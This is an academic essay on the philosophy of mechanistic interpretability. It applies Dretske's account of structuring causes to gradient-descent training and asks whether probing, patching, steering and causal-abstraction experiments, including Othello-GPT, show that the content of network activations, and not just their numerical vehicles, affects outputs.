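
Engineers have a complete causal account of every artificial neural network, which nobody has for a driver's brain. A network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result, called the unit's activation, passes to the next layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that researchers can observe and change these numbers as freely as their computing tools allow.

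Suppose one unit's activation is 1 whenever a photograph shows an animal with dark patches around its eyes. The next layer multiplies that 1 by a weight, and the product would be the same if the 1 had stood for a trombone in a sound recording. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, say that vehicles, such as this activation, interact to generate the network's output, while content helps us make sense of those interactions. This leaves open why the weights have the values they do.

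### Training a single weight

Engineers usually set a network's weights by gradient descent rather than by hand. They start with more or less arbitrary weights and choose a loss, a number that is higher the worse the network's output is. For each example, a program works out whether raising each weight slightly would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it.

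It is a good candidate for what Dretske called a structuring cause. Butlin applies Dretske's theory to AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activation may come to correlate with images of pandas. Because of this correlation, gradient descent tends to preserve weights through which the pattern leads to the output "panda". (In 1993 Dretske denied that anything artificial could be intelligent, because he thought that intelligence requires learning and that nothing artificial is a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in neural networks in *Explaining Behavior*.)

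We can follow the process exactly in a network with one weight. Let *h* be the activation of the eye-patch unit, which is 1 if the photo shows eye patches and 0 if it doesn't. Let *w* be the weight between this unit and the output. The output *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the animal's being a panda:

*p* = sigmoid(*wh*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*wh*)).

Each photo has a label *y*, which is 1 for a panda and 0 for anything else. A common choice of loss is the cross-entropy,

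*L* = −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is low when *p* is close to *y*. Its gradient, the rate at which it changes with *w*, is (*p* − *y*)*h*. Gradient descent therefore changes *w* by

η(*y* − *p*)*h*,

where η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps.

Let η be 1 and let *w* start at 0, so that *p* is 0.5 for every photo. If a photo shows eye patches and a panda, *w* goes up by 0.5. If it shows eye patches and a raccoon, *w* goes down by 0.5. If it shows no eye patches, *h* is 0 and *w* stays the same. Now suppose that 90% of the training photos with eye patches show pandas. The expected change for each such photo is

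0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.4.

As *w* rises, so does *p*, and the expected change, 0.9 − *p*, gets smaller. It reaches 0 when *p* is 0.9, which means that *w* is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. Single photos still move *w* up and down, but it settles near 2.2 if the engineers gradually lower the learning rate. Other proportions of pandas give other weights:

| Share of eye-patch photos that show pandas | Expected first change in *w* | Where *w* settles | Output when *h* = 1 |
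|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.4 | about 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −0.4 | about −2.2 | 0.1 |

Only the relation between eye patches and pandas differs from row to row, while the unit, the starting weight and the rule stay the same. If we kept the photos but made the unit respond to clouds, and half the cloudy photos showed pandas, *w* would stay near 0. So the connection is strong because of what the unit indicates. When the trained network receives a new photo, the eye patches trigger an output of 0.9, and the training photos explain why it is 0.9 rather than 0.5. The bird that learns to avoid monarchs was meant to illustrate this too, but here anyone with a computer can repeat the training and change only the correlation.

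### Only numbers enter the update

The formula for the update has terms for an activation, an output and a label, but no term for pandas. If someone typed in the same ones and zeros without any photos, *w* would end up with the same value. As with the electrode and the sea slug's synapse, Dretske's defenders can answer that the photos did affect the weight, through the numbers.

Hofmann and Schulte's objection, that animals learn from particular occasions and not from general correlations, also applies here, since each update depends on a single photo. But the general correlation explains why almost any large random sample of photos would have produced nearly the same weight. Suppose 90% of all photos with eye patches show pandas, and engineers train the network on a random 1,000 of them. In about 95% of such samples, between 88% and 92% of the photos will show pandas, and *w* will settle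 between about 2.0 and 2.4.

Ludwig's objection, that the meaning arrives too late, is harder to answer. At the first update, *w* is 0, so the unit has no effect on the output and, on Dretske's theory, represents nothing yet. The expected change of +0.4 therefore depends on the correlation and not on any representation. Later updates don't depend on whether the unit has acquired a function either. When *w* has reached 1, for example, *p* is about 0.73, and we can calculate the expected change, 0.9 − 0.73 = 0.17, from the correlation and the current output alone.

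*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related difficulty for teleosemantics, the family of theories that base content on functions. These theories explain what determines the content of states that a system already uses to guide its behaviour. They were not meant to explain how anything comes to represent in the first place. If that is right, training supports only part of Dretske's view. What a unit indicated helped to cause its present connections, but the fact that it represented something did not.

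### Features that always occur together

Suppose that every training photo with eye patches also contains bamboo, and that no other training photo does. Bamboo is then a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data even though the label is not about bamboo. A unit that responded to bamboo would have the same activation as the eye-patch unit on every training photo, so training would give it the same weight.

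If the network has both units, their weights receive identical updates. Both start at 0, so they stay equal, and their sum settles at ln 9. Each is therefore ln 3, or about 1.1. The trained network gives these outputs:

| Photo | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Eye patches and bamboo | ln 9 | 0.9 |
| Eye patches only | ln 3 | 0.75 |
| Bamboo only | ln 3 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

The network gives the same output for a panda in the snow as for a bamboo grove with no animals. Training depended on the correlation with the label, not on the difference between eye patches and bamboo.

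This makes it hard to say what the network's states represent. Williams and colleagues ask what would make a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, discusses an image classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. The information in its weights fits both the cats and the picture of the raccoon. We call the output a mistake because we already held the classifier to the standard of picking out only real cats.

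Engineers who suspect a shortcut can add photos of pandas in snow and of bamboo without pandas. The two weights then receive different updates, and the bamboo weight falls. So training can respond to the difference between two features, as long as some examples contain one without the other. Someone who bases content on training could accept that the contents of a network's states are only as specific as the differences in its training data.

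### Learning or design?

Training resembles designing a thermostat in that people choose the loss, the photos and the labels. If the labellers had mistaken the raccoons for pandas, the weight would have reflected their labels rather than the animals.

But none of these people had to know that the eye-patch unit existed. Unlike a thermostat's designer, an engineer who is wrong about which unit responds to eye patches will still get a weight of 2.2, because gradient descent sets the weight according to what the unit actually correlates with. In this respect, training is more like the bird's learning.

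Butlin argues that training gives the parts of a network functions, much as natural selection gives organs functions, because it preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects. But he denies that AlexNet has goals, and concludes that Dretske's conditions for agency are too weak. In his view, goals require something like reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards instead of correct answers and its outputs affect its next inputs. One such method stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after action *a* in situation *s*, and moves it in the direction of

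*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is the best action there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose opening a door earns nothing but leads to a button that earns 10 points and ends the game. If all estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and each update corrects the estimate fully, the first press raises the estimate for pressing the button to 10. The next time the program opens the door, the estimate for opening it rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. From then on, the program will open the door rather than take an immediate reward of 1 point, because of where the door leads.

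This is closer to the bird's case, because the connection depends on the results of acting as well as on what an internal state indicates. But it does not answer Ludwig, because the update still depends on rewards and estimates, not on whether any state already represents a door.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that the functions relevant to content come from the aims of the people who design, deploy and use a system, not from its training. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if its engineers trained it only to predict text. A part's function is whatever it does to contribute to the system's function. Hurshman had objected in 2024 that engineers cannot give functions to parts they know nothing about. The paper replies that some minerals in Roman concrete had a function the Romans knew nothing about.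 They form plate-like structures that resist fracture, which is why the concrete lasts in seawater.

This account suits researchers who want to know why a network fails at its current task. But it makes content a poor candidate for a structuring cause. If a park switched the two-unit network from finding pandas to finding bamboo, the functions of its units could change while every weight stayed the same.

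### Words or the things that words are about

Much of the recent debate concerns large language models. Engineers first train these networks to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. The token that actually comes next is the label *y*. If a unit is active in passages about Paris, and "Seine" often follows, training will strengthen the connection between the unit and "Seine". But facts about Paris and facts about sentences containing "Paris" occur together in the training data, much as eye patches did with bamboo, so it is unclear which the unit represents.

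In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Butlin argued that language models cannot understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Williams considers evidence that might suggest otherwise. For example, researchers gave language models prompts containing colour words and found that words for similar colours tended to produce similar patterns of activation. The match was modest but statistically significant. Williams warns that such a match could be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match between the activations and patterns in text. The match with colours helps give the activations content about colours only if the model's success at some task depends on that match. He thinks models trained only on text might meet this condition.

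Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) are more confident in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of doing so. They think language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote their training text. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

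For the second condition, they appeal mainly to further training in which people rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness. A program learns to predict these rankings, and its predictions serve as rewards for the language model. Training tends to preserve states that help the model give true answers, and it does so because of the information those states carry about the world.

A critic can reply that the rewards depend on what the raters believe. Where the raters share a false belief, training will favour the false answer. So truth and the raters' approval are another pair of features that usually, but not always, occur together. The facts still affect training, since they usually influence what raters believe. But the dependence on raters makes it doubtful that training selects for truth itself.

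On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a camera or body does not by itself give a model's states new content. In one of their examples, a robot used a language model to break instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps. The robot's successes and failures never changed the model's weights, so moving around added no content to the model's states. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they contrast this model with newer ones that learn from images, the robot's own position and its actions together. They also suggest that if networks do have contents, these may not match human concepts, because the training that produced them was so unlike a human life. Wojciech Kryszak objected in a comment that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such controllers have states with content,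 because they deny that having such states is enough for having a mind.

Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports Mandelkern and Linzen's view that language models inherit reference from human speakers. On this view, the words in the training text are not bare shapes, because people have a history of using them to refer to things. Rhee objects that this history does not explain how inherited reference could guide what a model does. He argues that human dealings with the world leave patterns in language, and that training turns these patterns into weights and activations that have effects.

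Rhee is right that the world influences the model in this way. If Paris had stood on a different river, people would have written different sentences, and the model would have had different weights. But a library on Twin Earth could contain exactly the same strings of letters as one on Earth. A model trained on it in the same way would have the same weights, even though its training text was about XYZ rather than water.

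### After training ends

Engineers often freeze a network's weights before people use it. If raccoons then became so common that only half of all photos with eye patches showed pandas, a one-weight network still in training would move its weight from 2.2 towards 0. A frozen one would keep outputting 0.9.

Someone could also type 2.2 into a network that had never received any training. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the general problem of a system that has the right internal organization but lacks the right history. It suggests that the states of such a system can acquire content once the system begins to learn from feedback. On that view, the untrained network might represent nothing at first, even though it gives the same output as the trained one for every photo.

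Butlin accepts a similar result for agency. A program that has stopped learning is still an agent if reinforcement learning produced its present behaviour. But a network trained to copy that program's outputs, by being shown the correct output for each input, is not an agent, even if it behaves in exactly the same way. This is a reasonable way to classify systems by how their behaviour came about, but it does not show that the history adds anything to a particular output. The training photos affect a frozen network only through its weights, and the typed-in network has the same weights.

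## Do experiments on a network's activations show that their content is used?

Researchers can change the activations a trained network produces for an input and see what happens to the output. They often describe the results by saying that the network uses information about a board, a city or a position in space. To judge such claims, we have to distinguish finding information in a network from showing that the information affects the output.

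### Reading a feature out of a network

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some feature of the input from a network's activations. A linear probe, one of the most widely used kinds, calculates a probability in the same way as the panda network's output:

P(feature) = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the list of activations in a layer, *w* is the list of the probe's weights, *w* · *h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and *b* is a constant. Training changes the probe but not the network.

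An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it does not show that the network depends on this information. For example, we could add a unit to the panda network that is active when a photo shows clouds, and give its connection to the output a weight of 0. A probe could then read from this unit whether a photo showed clouds, but the unit would not affect the network's output.

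A probe may also detect a different feature from the one its designers intended. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that uses a language model's activations to predict a word's grammatical category, and is right 85% of the time. The activations might encode only which word it is, since a probe could also do well by memorizing which words are nouns and which are verbs. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, researchers check for this by giving words random labels and training a probe to predict them. If that probe does just as well, the first could have memorized its answers too.

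*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the parts of the image that contained the objects changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

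The same gap appears in work on truthfulness. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that reads from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. It broke the probe down into simpler features and found that those most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones that affect the model's behaviour. Finding the features that do affect behaviour required removing features and observing what the model did.

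### Removing, patching and steering

Researchers can remove a feature if it corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how a model settles on a language to write in, uses the formula

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* − μ) · *d*)*d*,

where *d* is the direction, with length 1, and μ is the average activation. If μ is (0, 0), *d* is (1, 0) and *h* is (3, 4), then *h*′ is (0, 4). The first coordinate has gone and the second is unchanged. If the model then writes in the wrong language, the direction mattered.

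Patching copies an activation from the network's run on one input into its run on another. Suppose a language model completes "Paris stands on the river" with "Seine" and "Vienna stands on the river" with "Danube". Researchers could run the Vienna sentence but replace the activation at "Vienna" with the one from "Paris". Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measures the effect of such a patch by

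recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a score for the behaviour of interest. Let the score be how strongly the model prefers "Seine" to "Danube". If it is 4 for the Paris sentence (the clean run), −4 for the Vienna sentence (the corrupted run) and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 6/8, or 75%.

Steering adds a direction to an activation instead of copying one:

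*h*′ = *h* + α*d*,

where α controls the strength. The direction may come from a probe's weights, or from the average difference between activations for two kinds of input. Any large enough push might disrupt a network, so *Steering the Language Axis* also adds random vectors of the same length. The activations in that study have 2,048 dimensions, and a random direction in so large a space is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to *d*. If only *d* changes the language, the effect depends on the direction and not just on the size of the push.

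### Harding's conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed conditions for saying that a pattern of activation represents something. As Geiger and colleagues summarize them, a vehicle R represents a property P in a task if

1. R carries information about P;
2. the system uses that information to perform the task;
3. R can misrepresent P.

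Probes help test the first condition, and interventions help test the second. Patching can also help test the third, because it can put a network into the state it is normally in when a sentence is about Paris while it processes a sentence about Vienna.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to the first two but drops the third. Harding wanted misrepresentation to explain failure as representation explains success, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone. That may be true, because a network can represent a board correctly and still choose an illegal move. But there is another reason to keep the third condition, since a state that could never be wrong would carry information without having content that could be true or false.

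The second condition may require only that the state carrying the information affects the output, or it may require that the state has this effect *because* it carries the information. The experiments below test the first requirement directly, but it is harder to say whether they test the second.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from a list of earlier moves, each written as a square such as "C5". The network never received the rules or a picture of the board.

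After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that it had not just memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with an extra layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a similar probe on an untrained network.

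In the main experiment, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They did not change the list of moves. If *N* moves were legal on the edited board, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the edited board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Memorizing lists of moves would not explain the network's accuracy on these boards.

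Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong feature. A linear probe for black, white or empty was right at most 75% of the time, but one for "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is), "yours" or empty was right up to 99.6% of the time. They could then edit the network's representation of a square by adding a single vector. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

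The experiments can help us choose between possible contents. The vector for "mine" corresponds to a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's, so "black" would be the wrong content for it.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. The network may have a simpler way to find legal moves when few squares are empty. But editing its representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors on average compared with 1.988 for unedited predictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several mechanisms for the same task. The board representation can therefore affect the predictions without being the only influence on them.

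Later work extended the results to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on several versions of the game. A probe trained on the classic game could edit the network's representation of the board in one other version about as accurately as that version's own probe, even though the two probes were only moderately similar.

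### Space and geography in language models

Researchers have done similar experiments with ordinary language. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) found a three-dimensional space inside a model's activations that seemed to encode objects' relative positions. Adding a direction from this space, such as "right", changed the model's answer as intended in 74.3% of cases, and adding "above" did so in all 100 cases.

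*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) combined patching activations with removing features. In one task, the model had to follow a series of spatial instructions. Patching in activations for a different spatial state shifted its answers towards the path that state would have led to, especially in layers 14 to 18. Patching the final layers had little effect. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 14.5% on this task and by 29% on questions about orientation, while removing non-spatial features made almost no difference.

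*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about images. Adding vectors for opposite positions reversed a median of 64.6% of their answers about where objects were. As a control, the experimenters also tested random vectors of the same length.

Williams discusses an experiment on cities by Chen and colleagues. A probe had found directions in a model's activations that seemed to encode latitude and longitude. For a prompt about Tokyo, the researchers moved the activation closer to or further from the one that matched Tokyo's real coordinates. Moving it further away made the model significantly worse at naming the country. This shows that the activations affect the model's output, but it does not settle whether their content concerns real space.

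Williams makes two objections. The first is that the models had learned only to predict text, so he thinks their success should not be measured by whether they answer geography questions correctly. The second is that the researchers tested only whether the activations match real space. Most texts are right about where Tokyo is, so pushing an activation away from the city's real position probably also pushes it away from the position given in the texts. A better test would use towns that the training text consistently puts in the wrong place. If the activations encode the positions given in the texts, moving a town's activation towards its true coordinates should make the model worse at predicting the text.

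### Matching a network to an algorithm

A single edited feature tells us little about how the parts of a network work together. Researchers therefore also compare a whole network with a simple algorithm, using the idea of causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues define it by a condition on interventions:

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(ᵢ)).

*L* is the detailed model, here the network, and *H* is the simple one. *L*ᵢ is the network after an intervention *i*. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the simple model, and ω translates interventions. The equation requires that changing the network, running it and translating its state give the same result as translating the change and running the simple model with the translated change.

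Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two shapes and then two faces. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. A simple circuit for this task has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. It sets B₁ to 1 if A₁ = A₂, B₂ to 1 if A₃ = A₄, and C, the answer, to 1 if B₁ = B₂. Otherwise it sets each of these to 0.

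A small network does the same task with two hidden layers. If its inputs are *x*₁ to *x*₄, the units in the first hidden layer are

max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

Let *a* be the sum of the first two units and *b* the sum of the last two. When the inputs are 0 or 1, *a* is 1 if the first two inputs differ and 0 if they match, and *b* does the same for the other two. The second hidden layer contains max(0, *a* − *b*), max(0, *b* − *a*), *a* and *b*. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

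*Y* = max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)).

The translation counts *Y* = 0 as the answer 1 and any higher value as 0. It sets B₁ to 1 if the first two hidden units are equal, and B₂ to 1 if the other two are. The minus signs are essential because with +0.99 in both places, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give 1.98, and the answer would wrongly be 0.

Now run the network on (0, 0, 0, 0), but copy the first two hidden units from its run on (1, 0, 0, 0). The first hidden layer changes from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0). Then *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and *Y* is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer flips from 1 to 0. The corresponding change to the circuit sets B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 1, and C also becomes 0. Here are that patch and two others:

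| Input | First hidden pair copied from | First hidden layer after patch | *Y* | Network's answer | Circuit's B₁, B₂ → C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | no patch | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | no patch | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0 → 0 |
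| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 → 1 |

Copying the pair (1, 0) changes the answer from 1 to 0 when the faces match and from 0 to 1 when they differ. Both results follow from the circuit. These patches also put the first pair in the state that normally goes with different shapes, although the shapes are the same, so that pair meets Harding's third condition.

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own group of units. In a network that learned the equality task by gradient descent, researchers could not match B₁ and B₂ to separate groups of units, but they could after rotating the space of activations. For example, two units might encode a variable in their *sum*. To patch that variable from (5, 1) into (1, 3), we combine the first pair's sum, 6, with the second pair's difference, −2. The patched pair is (2, 4), which contains neither of the values from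 (5, 1).

Researchers score such a match by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Asiaee points out that the score depends on which patches researchers try. Swapping each internal variable with a probability of 10% is a much milder test than doing so with a probability of 50%, so scores from the two tests support different claims.

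### Activations that no input produces

A patch or a push can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. Suppose the first hidden pair in the equality network is set to (1, 1) while the input is (0, 0, 0, 0). No input produces (1, 1), because one unit is active only if *x*₁ is larger and the other only if *x*₂ is larger. The two units are equal, so the translation treats the shapes as the same and the circuit outputs 1. But *a* is 2, *Y* is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network outputs 0. Geiger and colleagues restrict this kind of abstraction to changes that stay within what the network does on its inputs, so this mismatch does not count against them.

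It is harder to tell which states are normal in large networks. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three popular methods of intervention and found that all three produced activations unlike the network's usual ones. This can be harmless, for example when later layers multiply the unusual part of an activation by 0, so that it has no effect on them.

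In other cases, an experiment can appear to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues describe a small network that gives inputs of class A a positive score and inputs of class B a score of 0. One of its units computes

max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄),

which is 0 for every ordinary input of either class. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the class-B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's value becomes 0.5. The score is now positive, so it looks as if we have found how the network recognizes class A. But the whole score comes from a unit that plays no part in recognizing class A normally. If we move the activation to the nearest point between ordinary class-A activations, the score falls back to 0.

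Such a hidden route may also have effects that appear only in some contexts, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues developed a training method that keeps patched activations closer to normal ones. In an artificial task, mappings that produced activations closer to normal also worked better on classes outside their training data.

This worry also applies to Othello-GPT's impossible boards, since no sequence of legal moves leads to them. But a hidden route would have to produce nearly the right set of legal moves for 1,000 different boards, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

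### Translations that fit any algorithm

A network can also count as carrying out an algorithm largely because of how we translate between the two. In a second circuit for the equality task, one part, D₁, compares the first two inputs. Another part, D₂, works out the whole answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Nothing in the circuit depends on D₁. But the circuit still counts as carrying out the original algorithm if we translate D₁ as B₁ and "D₁ and D₂ have the same value" as B₂ = 1. For example, if the shapes match and the faces differ, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0, which is correct because the faces differ.

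The difficulty is that to intervene on B₁ under this translation while keeping B₂ the same, we have to change D₁ and also replace the rule that D₂ follows. Geiger and colleagues accept that many people would deny that this circuit really uses the algorithm.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a much more general result. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs, that for each possible output every layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's parts.

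Roughly, the translation can then work like a giant lookup table. Every input leaves its own pattern of activation, so the table can assign that pattern whatever values the algorithm has for that input. When we change one of those values, the table finds an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. (This is like the objection that a wall can add numbers if we label its features freely enough, except that here the match also covers interventions.)

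Sutter and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". With a flexible enough translation, they matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights on 100% of patches, even though those models cannot do the task. Linear translations, which include rotations, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

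Restricting researchers to linear translations avoids the problem in practice but assumes that networks encode features linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do not. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) add that a match with an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network carries it out.

Geiger and colleagues reply that even a strange translation gives researchers control over a network, so they accept that the network implements the algorithm. But they don't think every such claim explains much. They think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untested inputs. A lookup table made for one set of inputs gives no basis for predicting what the network will do with others, while an algorithm that the network follows using its own natural parts may well extend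 to them.

### Does the meaning matter or only the vector?

Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "feature" for both a direction in a network's activations, which is a vehicle, and a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, which is a content. If someone reports that changing the sentiment feature changed the output, the report is clearly true of the direction, but saying that the output changed because of what the direction represents is a further claim.

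All these experiments change the vehicles of content. Patching replaces some numbers with others, and any change in content comes with the change in numbers. Baumgartner thinks Woodward's definition requires a separate intervention on content, which a patch does not provide. Someone who thinks only the vector matters can therefore describe every result as arithmetic, without mentioning content.

We can support this view by reinterpreting the numbers, as we did with the inference device's letters. Othello-GPT receives only an arbitrary index for each square. Suppose we rotate the board 180 degrees, so that the index we read as A4 now stands for H5. The rotation leaves the starting position unchanged, so every legal game is still legal. On the new reading, a vector that represented a disc on A4 represents one on H5, but the network makes the same predictions after the same edits. The experiments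 support the claim that the network encodes the arrangement of the discs, but they cannot show which of these two squares a vector is about.

Some evidence does support a causal role for content. In the equality network, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur when the shapes differ, and swapping one for the other would not have changed the answer. On List and Menzies's test, representing that the shapes differ is therefore a better difference-maker than the exact vector. Similarly, in *MetaOthello*, edits made with one game's vectors also worked on another game's boards.

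However, a critic can point out that each vector's entries add up to 1. This numerical property is much simpler than the property shared by the strings in Dennett's black boxes, so someone could probably understand the equality network without mentioning shapes. Content may do more to explain an effect in a large language model, if thousands of patterns have that effect and the only manageable description of them is that they go with cities in Japan.

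New cases give the best evidence about this. Suppose someone trains a network on shapes and faces and later gives it arrows. We can work out from the weights after the first hidden layer what each value of the hidden pair will do, but not which value two arrows will produce. If the pair represents sameness in general, two upward arrows should put it into the state for "same", and patches from trials with arrows should work on trials with faces. If this fails, the pair represented at most the sameness of some familiar things. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and others used this approach on language models. Finding the variables that affected a model's answers helped them predict how well it would do on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

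Success on new cases is evidence that a translation was not just made to fit the old ones, and it can rule out contents that are too narrow. It does not show that content adds an influence beyond that of the numbers, because running the whole network on the arrows would give the same prediction. How much this matters depends on where the content comes from. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a state between a network's input and its output may get its content from its causal role there, given what the inputs and outputs represent. On this view, if the inputs and outputs keep representing the same things, nobody can change the state's content without changing the vector or the weights. An experiment is therefore not flawed because it changes the numbers along with the content, just as a test of a gas's temperature is not flawed because heating the gas speeds up its molecules. But wide content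 can differ while the vector and the weights stay the same, as with language models trained on Earth and on Twin Earth. Every experiment on the activations would then have the same result in both models.

Researchers can also establish a state's effects without knowing what it means. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that language models may contain states that we can locate, change and connect to behaviour even though no human concept describes what they represent. An engineer could remove such a state and predict how the model's answers would change without being able to say what the state was about.
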